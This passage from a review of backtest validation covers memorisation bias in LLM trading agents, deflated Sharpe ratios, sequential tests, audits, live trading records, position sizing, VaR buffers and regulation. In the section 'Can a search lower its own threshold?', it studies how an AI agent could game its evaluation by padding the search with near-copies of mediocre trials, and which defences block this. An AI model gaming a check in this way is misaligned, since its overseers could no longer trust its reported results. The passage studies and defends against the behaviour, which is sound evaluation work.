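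Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs, for example by removing news or replacing prices with random ones, and found that 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, but an agent that nearly always recommends buying large technology companies would give the same result. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022, and accuracy on the first half of 2022 rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

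Testing only on later data avoids the problem but leaves a short record. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains models only on text from before a chosen date. In its tests of stock forecasts based on news, models with access to later text had higher Sharpe ratios than their dated counterparts. The ratios were 3.52 versus 3.37, 3.65 versus 3.20 and 1.46 versus 0.86, so the size of the bias varied a lot between models.

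### Two decades and more than 100 stocks

Early studies of trading agents used very small samples. FinMem was tested on five stocks and FinAgent on six, each over six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) began by repeating the original kind of test. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla was 2.68, but the repeat test produced 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another.

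They then tested both agents from 2004 to 2024 on stocks drawn from the S&P 500's historical membership, including companies that later left the market. On 91 randomly selected stocks, holding each stock had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. They also measured returns beyond those explained by market exposure in two groups of stocks, and neither agent earned a statistically significant one in either group.

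Li, Kim and colleagues also compared years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20% with years when it fell by at least 20%.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, rising years | Sharpe ratio, falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Holding each stock | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The paper concludes that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. Caution alone doesn't explain the low Sharpe ratios in rising markets, because an investor who keeps half the money in cash earns half the excess return with half the volatility, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The low ratios must come from badly timed trades, trading costs, or a backtest that pays no interest on cash. FinMem did trade heavily, paying five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent.

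The evidence on falling markets is also limited. Only 2008 counts as a falling year, because the S&P 500's loss in 2022 was slightly below the 20% threshold. The agents did worse than an investor who held the stocks throughout, even though the models may have been trained on accounts of the 2008 crash, which should have helped them.

### A search that logs every trial

Gençay built a system, described in *What survives honest evaluation?*, that counts an agent's trials automatically. The agent assembles each strategy from an approved list of features, such as the return over the past 252 days, and can't write code. The list leaves out anything that uses future prices. The system sends invalid requests back to the agent for correction and records every backtest in a ledger, so the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) uses the full number of trials.

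Gençay tested the system on 453 large US stocks and on 39 exchange-traded funds. For the stocks, the system searched data from 2017–2021, and Gençay held back 2022–2025. For the funds, it searched data from 2007–2016, and he held back 2017–2025. The costs included commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of large trades on prices, and fees for borrowing shares. The table shows the best strategy from each search and an "oracle" that Gençay planted to see whether the tests would catch it.

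| Search | Sharpe ratio, search period | DSR | PBO | Sharpe ratio, held-out period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks, 100 candidates | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks, 100 candidates | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, stocks, five shorter searches | – | 0.15–0.29 | – | 0.59–0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| Planted oracle | 34.7 | 1.00 | – | 51.5 |

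GPT-4.1's best stock strategy bet against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 from holding all the stocks. But the best of 102 trials would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck alone, which left the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) below the usual threshold of 0.95. The strategy then earned 4.7% over the four held-out years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was only 0.01 because most of the other candidates lost money, so the strategy still ranked above them after its own profits had almost disappeared.

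The oracle trades on the next day's return. It passes both DSR and PBO because those methods test whether luck could explain a result, and luck can't explain a Sharpe ratio of 35. Held-out data doesn't expose the leak either, since the oracle uses the next day's return there too. Analysts therefore have to prevent leakage in the data and the software before they calculate any statistics. The oracle is an extreme case, and the experiment didn't include a small leak, which would be harder to spot.

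The system rejected every strategy the models found, but that doesn't show they were all worthless. Gençay requires the 95% confidence interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio to exclude zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would pass that test only about 17% of the time with four years of data, and 32% with nine. Holding the 453 stocks, which had a ratio of 0.60 over four years, would probably have failed too. An S&P 500 fund passed on the nine-year sample with a ratio of 0.85. The five shorter searches all found similar strategies that made money on held-out data, and the test can't show whether those strategies had real merit.

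Gençay also entered a rule-based gold-trading system that was already in use. It earned 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, a period in which gold returned 257%.

Stronger models than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 now exist and may propose better strategies, but the shortage of data would be the same. A larger search also raises the threshold, by a factor of about 1.5 when the number of trials increases from 100 to 10,000.

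### Can a search lower its own threshold?

In a follow-up study, Gençay began applying the luck threshold during the search. A candidate becomes the leader only if it beats both the previous best result and the threshold for the trials run so far. At the end, the system checks the leader against the final threshold and can report that it found nothing.

The agent found nothing in 36 of 37 searches with this rule, whereas all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. No selected strategy in any of the 53 searches had a held-out Sharpe ratio clearly above zero. The rule is more lenient than the usual DSR standard, because a strategy needs a DSR of only 0.5 to pass. The earlier strategy with a ratio of 1.69 would have passed.

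Once the threshold is part of the search, an agent can lower it by adding mediocre trials. To test this, Gençay inserted 30 near-copies of average strategies into 12 recorded searches, and the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum variance in advance limited the fall to 0.05, and allowing the threshold only to rise prevented any fall. Without either defence, four of the 12 searches then accepted a new strategy, compared with one under each defence.

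There is little evidence that a model would do this without prompting. When GPT-4.1 had access to the threshold, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it had only the raw results. With a threshold that could only rise, the share was 64%. Each figure comes from three searches, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Gençay also tried stopping a search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row. This ended searches after eight or nine trials, at a cost of about $0.10. Stopping early saves money if there is nothing to find, but it could end a search before a good idea appears.

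None of the searches included a strategy known to be good, so the study can't measure how often the system rejects good strategies. The rate is probably high. With the minimum variance that Gençay set, the Sharpe ratio threshold after 100 trials is at least 0.88. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would exceed that threshold in a five-year backtest at most about 20% of the time.

### Checking the results every day

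A similar problem arises when an analyst monitors a strategy and stops at the first significant result, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes PROMOTE, a test that remains valid however often the analyst checks.

The test works like a series of bets. The analyst freezes the strategy's code and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each day, the strategy's return after costs becomes a score between −1 and 1, and the analyst bets a fraction λ of the stake on it:

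new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × score)

With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.5 multiplies the stake by 1.05 and a score of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.95. PROMOTE averages the results of five fixed values of λ. If the expected score is never positive, the stake can't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the stake's chance of reaching 20 to at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs.

An analyst testing several strategies divides the 5% among them. If 24 strategies get equal shares, each one's stake must grow from 1 to 480. A revised strategy counts as a new one, so its stake starts again at 1 and it uses some of what is left of the 5%.

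Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 histories in which none of 24 calendar-based rules had real merit. Repeated ordinary significance tests accepted at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories, while PROMOTE never accepted one. In another simulation, an agent chose which random strategies to register after seeing their past results, and PROMOTE falsely accepted a strategy in 1.77% of cases. The false acceptance rate rose to 18.4% when every strategy was given the full 5% error allowance instead of a share of it.

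The protection comes at the cost of long delays. In further simulations, they added a real effect to one of the rules:

| Added return before costs, per year | Chance of acceptance within 11.4 years | Median wait when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 10.2 years |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 9.2 years |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 6.9 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4.2 years |

On real prices from 2015 to 2026, PROMOTE accepted none of the 24 rules, and the largest stake reached only 1.93. Repeated ordinary tests accepted a rule based on January returns in 2016, but that rule lost 0.90% a year over the whole period. Rejecting all 24 was reasonable, since only two had a positive average return and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year.

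A change in market regime is a more serious problem. PROMOTE limits the chance of accepting a strategy that never had a positive expected score, but a strategy can build up a large stake in good years and pass after its advantage has gone. Benhamou and colleagues therefore suggest that approvals expire and that each renewal start a new test. Each new test must use a smaller share of the 5%, so under their example schedule a single strategy would need a stake of 33 the first time, 132 the second and 296 the third. Scores also cannot fall below −1, which hides the full size of rare large losses, so a strategy that occasionally crashes could pass more easily than it should.

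### Automated audits of a backtest

Trial counts and betting tests assume that the software calculated the returns correctly. Chan and Lee address this with an "evaluation contract", a set of rules for when trades take place, what idle cash earns and how much trading costs. Their program, QuantCortex, stops the backtest if, for example, a forecast uses data that was not available at the time or the cash returns are incomplete. It can also rerun the same portfolio decisions with one rule changed.

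A strategy that buys the past week's losers among US sector funds had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 with correct timing. The ratio fell to 0.06 when the backtest mistakenly gave each new portfolio the return from just before the trade, because that return included the losses that had led the strategy to buy those funds. A disappointing backtest can therefore still contain a timing error.

The results also depended on trading costs and random seeds. Removing a charge of 0.13% on every purchase and sale raised average returns by 0.57 to 1.81 percentage points a year and moved a machine-learning model from second to first place on country funds. When Chan and Lee ran the model with five random seeds on the sector funds, only one of the five beat the best simple rule. A researcher who reported only that seed would hide four trials. The program can't recover missing trials. Chan and Lee could not calculate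 the DSR of one strategy they audited because it predated the audit and had no complete record of earlier experiments.

Wang found a large timing error in how backtests handle news. A simple rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and shorted them after bad ones earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used the publication time and traded at the next opening price. Headlines published after the market closed accounted for the entire apparent profit.

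To catch such errors, Wang's software replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checks that the information given to the agent up to that day stays the same. It caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the agent made decisions on the chosen days. With other days, it missed every leak that lasted one evening in the 2026 data. The check can't detect history that the model has memorised, because that history isn't in the data the model receives.

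### Live trading records

A model can't have memorized the outcomes of live trading, because they don't exist yet when developers train it. The first well-known contest, Alpha Arena, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in October and November 2025. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six lost money. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the final balances ranged from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. The average was about $7,050.

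Other live tests were more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents could trade profitably in real time, although none was consistently best. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on general benchmarks did not necessarily trade better. The agent in *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) gained 13.5% trading Tesla shares from 11 May to 26 June 2026, while the shares fell by 14.7%. Its annualised Sharpe ratio was 4.1, but the standard error over 33 trading days is about 2.8. The agent was also the best of those entered, so its result probably includes a good deal of luck.

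Wang covered a longer period, replaying the market from 2 January to 11 November 2026 and in 2020 and 2022. For three of the six models, all the 2026 data came after training. None of the 91 runs earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each model would be unreliable. The agents followed risk instructions. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 points and its largest loss by 9 points.

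The largest live record is also discouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded speculative crypto tokens with users' money for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. A 2.3% fee on every trade made it hard to profit. In a second system, which ran from June to August 2026 with mostly simulated money at live prices, 41% of completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders. That sample came from a leaderboard and may over-represent successful traders. Even without fees, the second system would have lost about $148,000 by late July.

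Poor risk control contributed to the losses in the second system. In both calm and turbulent markets, the agents typically chose fivefold leverage, meaning each position was worth five times the money backing it. Barton and colleagues found that a risk setting chosen by the user strongly affected this leverage. Requiring agents to state how far the price could move before they lost the position did not make them more careful.

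The first system also gives some evidence about whether similar AI agents trade together. All its accounts used the same language model, and on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about many institutions relying on similar systems is therefore realistic, at least for small markets. But most short periods contained both buying and selling, so even agents with the same model did not always act alike.

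## How can decisions allow for regimes that validation has not covered?

Investors and banks must choose a position size or a risk limit before they know what the next regime will be like. They can hold less than the backtest would justify, plan for losses larger than any in the data, or decide in advance when to stop using the strategy. Each precaution costs some profit if the backtest turns out to be right.

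### How large should the position be?

The Kelly rule, from 1956, chooses the position that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) gives the two main criticisms of it as large short-term risk and high sensitivity to estimation errors. Let S be the strategy's true Sharpe ratio and v the annual volatility of the position as a share of the investor's capital. With normal returns and continuous trading, the long-run growth rate above the risk-free rate is

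growth = S × v − v²/2

The first term is the expected profit. The second is the growth lost to volatility, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover. Growth is highest at v = S and falls to zero at v = 2S, so an investor who takes more than twice the Kelly position should expect to lose money even with a good strategy.

The best strategy of 100 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. The James–Stein method in *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* estimated its true ratio at 0.31, whereas subtracting the luck threshold of 1.27 would give 0.23. The table shows the median change in wealth after one year, relative to cash.

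| Position | Volatility | True ratio 1.5 | True ratio 0.31 | True ratio 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly for 1.5 | 150% | +208% | −48% | −68% |
| Half of that | 75% | +133% | −5% | −25% |
| Kelly for 0.31 | 31% | +52% | +5% | −5% |
| Half of that | 15.5% | +25% | +4% | −1% |

The position best for the backtested ratio would halve the investor's wealth in a typical year if the true ratio is 0.31. Many investors bet half of the Kelly amount as a precaution, but even that would lose money here. The danger is greater than the table shows because prices can jump. If the strategy has a volatility of 10% before borrowing, the first row requires a position of 15 times the investor's capital, and a sudden loss of 7% would wipe out that capital.

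*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the right fraction of the Kelly position as s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the true values across strategies and τ² is the variance of the estimation noise. An investor should therefore bet at most half Kelly when τ² is at least as large as s². In the example, the observed ratios have a variance of 0.25, of which about 0.2 is noise, so the fraction is 0.05/0.25, or about one fifth. An investor who reduces both the estimate and the bet applies the same correction twice.

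Fitting the parameters of one strategy calls for a similar haircut. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) separates how much better fitted parameters look than they are from how far they fall short of the best possible ones. In the simplest case, an analyst combines m uncorrelated signals using the weights that did best over y years. An unbiased estimate of the future Sharpe ratio is then SR − (m − 1)/(y × SR), where SR is the in-sample ratio. With six signals, five years and an in-sample ratio of 1.5, the estimate is 0.83. Halving every backtested Sharpe ratio is cruder, and too lenient for weak signals, which *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* finds especially vulnerable to overfitting.

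These haircuts correct for luck in the sample, but they don't allow for a regime missing from it. The strategy in the earlier example earns 10% a year with 8% volatility in calm markets, and loses 20% a year with 25% volatility in turbulent ones. An analyst who ran one trial on ten calm years has no selection bias to correct, so the Kelly position is 15.6 times capital.

The full-Kelly position has positive long-run growth only if the market is turbulent less than 7% of the time. The limit is 14% for half Kelly and 21% for quarter Kelly, and no position makes money if the market is turbulent more than 33% of the time. Three turbulent months would typically cost the full-Kelly investor 93% of their capital and the quarter-Kelly investor 27%, but if the calm continues, quarter Kelly gives up 56% of the maximum growth rate. The investor has to judge how much turbulence to allow for.

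Options offer another kind of protection. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* proves that adding an option can make a Kelly strategy robust to estimation errors. The proof applies only to a model where the price can move to one of two values in each period, and real markets can move in ways that model leaves out.

### Using several risk forecasts

A bank whose models disagree can apply its limit to the highest forecast. Suppose its VaR may not exceed $10 million. After 1,000 calm days, the three simple models in the earlier example all gave a VaR of 2.3% of the position, so the bank could hold $435 million. After five daily losses of 5%, the exponentially weighted model gave 6.3% and the moving average 2.5%. The bank could then hold $159 million under the highest forecast, compared with $400 million under the lowest.

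The rule does not protect the bank from the first loss, because the models agreed until then. A 5% fall costs the bank about $22 million, more than twice its limit. Under the rule, the bank must then sell more than $270 million of the asset in a falling market, possibly alongside other banks. After 60 calm days, historical simulation still gives 5.0%, so the bank can hold only $200 million instead of the $385 million that the exponentially weighted model would allow.

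Using the highest forecast can also be costly in quiet periods. *Risk models-at-risk* found that the most conservative VaR for the Dow Jones index could be four times the least conservative, even in the calm years after the Second World War. A bank could reduce the forced selling by applying the highest forecast only to new positions, but it would then keep more risk at the start of a crisis.

### Learning from past VaR errors

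Christophe Boucher, Jón Danielsson, Patrick Kouontchou and Bertrand Maillet, who wrote *Risk models-at-risk*, proposed adding a buffer to each forecast based on the model's own record:

1. Compare the past year's daily VaR forecasts with the returns that followed.
2. Find the smallest amount that, if added to every forecast, would have made the model pass a VaR backtest.
3. Repeat this for every past year, and add the largest amount found so far to the next forecast.

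Suppose a model gave a 99% VaR of 2.3% every day for 250 days, and losses exceeded it ten times. A standard test of frequency at the 5% level accepts between one and six exceptions. If the seventh-largest loss was 3.2%, raising the VaR to 3.2% leaves six exceptions, so the correction is 0.9 percentage points. The corrected model only just passes, with more than twice the 2.5 exceptions expected.

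Boucher and colleagues also tested whether exceptions cluster and whether they are larger than the model implies. They applied nine models to the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2011. For a daily 95% VaR, the corrections for the frequency test were as follows.

| Model | Average VaR | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially weighted moving average | 1.59% | 0.98 points |
| GARCH | 1.61% | 1.13 points |
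| Historical simulation | 1.60% | 2.61 points |
| Cornish–Fisher (adjusts a normal VaR for skewness and fat tails) | 1.26% | 8.29 points |

The paper's conclusion that historical simulation is close to the best method doesn't fit these figures, because historical simulation needs more than twice the correction of the two leading models. *Learning by Failing*, an earlier paper on the correction method, put the minimum correction at 10% to 40% of the VaR.

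The buffer assumes that a model's future errors will be no larger than its past ones. A model with a short, calm record would therefore get a small buffer, even if it later needed a large one. Boucher and colleagues report that ten years of data are enough to find about 80% of the largest correction, even from an unusually quiet starting date. This is surprising because the biggest corrections came around 1929 and 2008, and many ten-year periods include neither. Finding almost the whole correction took between 18 and 46 years of data, depending on the model.

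A simulation shows why no single correction suits every sample. Boucher and colleagues generated returns from a market with two regimes and fat tails, then estimated a normal GARCH model on 1,000 days at a time. The true annualised 99% VaR was 59.7%, and the model's average estimate was 41.3%. The necessary correction averaged 18.4 percentage points, but ranged from an increase of 38.9 points to a reduction of 18.0.

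The model with the smallest past correction is the best of nine trials, so its record probably includes some luck and its buffer is likely to be too small.

Unlike the highest current forecast, the buffer does not grow during a crisis milder than the worst year on record, so it does not add to forced selling then. But it permanently reduces the position a bank can hold under a fixed limit. For the exponentially weighted model, adding 0.98 percentage points to a VaR of 1.59% reduces that position by 38%.

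### Scenarios outside the sample

In a stress test, the analyst chooses a loss and calculates whether the investor could survive it, without estimating how likely it is. For the two-regime strategy, a bad scenario might be six turbulent months in which the result is two standard deviations below average. The average result would be a 10% loss, and the two standard deviations would add 35%, for a total loss of 45%. An investor willing to lose 20% of their capital could then put only 44% of it into the strategy, and would earn 4.4% a year above the risk-free rate in calm markets.

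Boucher and colleagues discuss two objections to choosing the scenario by hand. A very severe scenario may be implausible, and a milder one may leave out worse outcomes that are just as plausible. They add that a bank that wants to hide its risks can pick harmless scenarios.

Boucher and colleagues tested one set of shocks over a year, in which shares and commodities fell by 30%, property by 40% and bonds by 20%. A portfolio of 70% shares, 15% property and 15% commodities would lose 31.5%. On average, the scenarios required VaR multiples about 80% higher than the corrections based on past errors from 1986 to 2011, and they called the stress test very conservative. But a scenario is supposed to go beyond that history, so the comparison can't establish that a severe one is excessive. It can still show that a scenario is too mild, since a scenario should be at least as bad as what has already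 happened.

A better way to find scenarios is to start from the position and ask what would ruin it. A fund that has borrowed money might be ruined by a smaller loss if its lenders also demand repayment. The scenario should also include sales by other traders.

### Starting small and stopping on time

A fund can begin with a tenth of its intended position and increase it if the results are good. This limits early losses, but the live results are weak evidence of the strategy's true Sharpe ratio. In the Kelly example, the estimate of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.2 if the true ratios are normally distributed. A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in the first live year should raise the estimate only to 0.36, and five such years would raise it to 0.51.

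Small trades are more useful for finding practical errors. If the cost of a trade varies with a standard deviation of 0.2%, 400 trades measure the average cost to within about 0.01 percentage points. They also show whether the data arrive on time, but not how far a full-sized position would move the price, so the fund should check costs again after each increase in position size.

A stopping rule sets the loss at which the fund will close the position. The table assumes a position with 10% volatility and a constant size, and measures the loss from the starting capital.

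| Loss limit | Chance of ever stopping a strategy with a true ratio of 1.5 | Chance with a true ratio of 0.31 | Median time to stop a strategy with a true ratio of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 54% | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 0.2% | 29% | 8.8 years |
| 30% | 0.01% | 16% | 20 years |

A manager who trusts the backtested ratio of 1.5 would expect a 20% loss limit to almost never stop a working strategy. At the more realistic ratio of 0.31, it stops one 29% of the time. The limit is also slow to stop a worthless strategy. Its main purpose is to cap losses, but a sudden price jump can still push them past 20%.

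The manager should fix the stopping rule before trading begins, because it is easy to find a reason to wait once losses have started. Trying several loss limits on the backtest and keeping the best one adds to the number of trials and so to the risk of overfitting. The rule should also state when the fund may start trading again, to reduce the risk of missing a rebound like the one in August 2007.

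### Should a strategy need a causal explanation?

A manager who knows why a strategy makes money may be able to stop trading it when that reason disappears, without waiting for years of returns. For example, a fund that profits by buying from investors who must sell quickly can monitor how many such sellers there are and how many other funds are competing to buy from them.

López de Prado (2023) writes in *Causal Factor Investing* that virtually all journal articles on factor investing report associations without identifying the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Without this graph, a researcher can't know which variables to control for.

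Controlling for the wrong variable can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose cheapness has a true effect of +0.2 on a stock's return over the next year, and analysts' ratings at the end of the year rise equally with cheapness and with the return. If cheapness and the random parts of returns and ratings all have the same variance, a regression that includes the ratings will estimate the effect of cheapness as −0.4. This regression will also fit past returns better than the correct one, which leaves the ratings out. A fund that relied on the estimate would buy expensive stocks when it should buy cheap ones. *Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency* (Lopez de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2025) shows that errors in a factor model can be large enough to reverse buying and selling in this way.

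But an investor doesn't always need to know the cause. In the example, nobody knows the year-end ratings at the time of the trade, so a strict rule about timing would also have excluded them. A variable that is available in time and has a stable relationship with returns can help forecast them without causing them, just as a barometer helps forecast rain. The causal argument is stronger when regimes change, because a correlation that comes from a shared cause can vanish when that cause changes.

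In standard portfolio theory, the best trade-off between average return and variance depends only on the means and covariances of the assets' returns, so an investor who knew these exactly would not need a causal model. An article for the CFA Institute (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that, with misspecified factors, even perfect estimates of means and covariances produce suboptimal portfolios. This could be true only if the perfect estimates were for the factors and the model linking them to the assets was wrong.

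The live evidence is also weak. According to MathInvestor's *Can factor investing become scientific?*, López de Prado points to an index of several US equity factors that had a Sharpe ratio of 0.29 from 2007 to 2022. The standard error over 15 years is 0.26, so the true ratio could plausibly be from −0.2 to 0.8. Overfitting or competition could explain a low ratio just as well as a missing causal theory.

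In practice, researchers may be unable to agree on the causes. *Rethinking Beta* (2025) draws seven causal graphs for the relationship between a stock's return and the market's. The market may move the stock, a large company may move the index, or the same news may move both. The paper considers the last of these the most plausible starting point. A researcher who tries several graphs and keeps the one with the best backtest adds to the number of trials. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) considers a correctly specified factor model unlikely after decades of failed attempts, and warns that small errors matter most in volatile periods. If a model's estimate of a stock's sensitivity to the market is off by 0.1, the resulting error is 0.1 percentage points when the market moves by 1%, and 1 percentage point when it moves by 10%.

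CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing*, a reply to López de Prado and Vincent Zoonekynd, suggests treating correlation and causation as layers of reasoning rather than as alternatives. ADIA Lab's *Correcting the Factor Mirage* includes a checklist investors can use to question a manager about causes. The manager's explanation is most useful if the manager writes it down before the backtest and names an observation that would disprove it. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee future profits, because competitors can exploit the same cause.

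### What the rules require

In their guidance on model risk, US and UK regulators do not ask banks to report how many trials they ran. Regulators pay more attention to changing markets, but their requirements vary.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It mentions testing on later periods as one option and describes monitoring as a way to check whether a model still works when market conditions change. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, an approach similar to starting small.

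The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but supervisors can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The UK text is more specific about regimes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. The authority, part of the Bank of England, expects these banks to test models on past data from varied market conditions and on plausible future scenarios. It also expects them to compare each model with alternatives where practicable, set thresholds for acceptable performance, and consider restricting a model that breaches them.

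In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority also asks banks to record each model's "operating boundaries", the range of data used to estimate it, and to assume that model risk is higher outside that range. A bank using a model estimated on ten calm years would therefore assume higher model risk as soon as volatility rose above anything in those years. The principles still apply, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) extended them to how these banks assess their stress-test models.

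The Basel Committee's market-risk standard builds a past crisis into the capital calculation. A bank searches a history going back at least to 2007 for the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio. It calculates expected shortfall for that period using only the risk factors with a long enough history, then scales the result up to allow for the factors it left out. If expected shortfall is 12% for the stressed period, and today's is 3.0% with all factors and 2.5% with the smaller set, the bank uses 12% × 3.0/2.5, or 14.4%.

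This keeps capital from falling too far in calm periods, but it prepares the bank for a repeat of one past crisis. Danielsson and colleagues warned in their VoxEU column that a model calibrated to a single crisis, often 2008, is unlikely to perform well in the next one. Boucher and colleagues objected to the 2013 proposal for this method because it had no explicit criterion for the size of the adjustment.

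In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule, adopted in December 2020, treats backtests advertised by investment advisers as hypothetical performance. An adviser must have procedures to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience, and must give that audience enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. That information could reasonably include the number of trials, but the rule does not explicitly require it. The rule also does not require the backtest to include a crisis. An investor who receives an advertised backtest should therefore ask how many versions the adviser tried and which market conditions the data cover.
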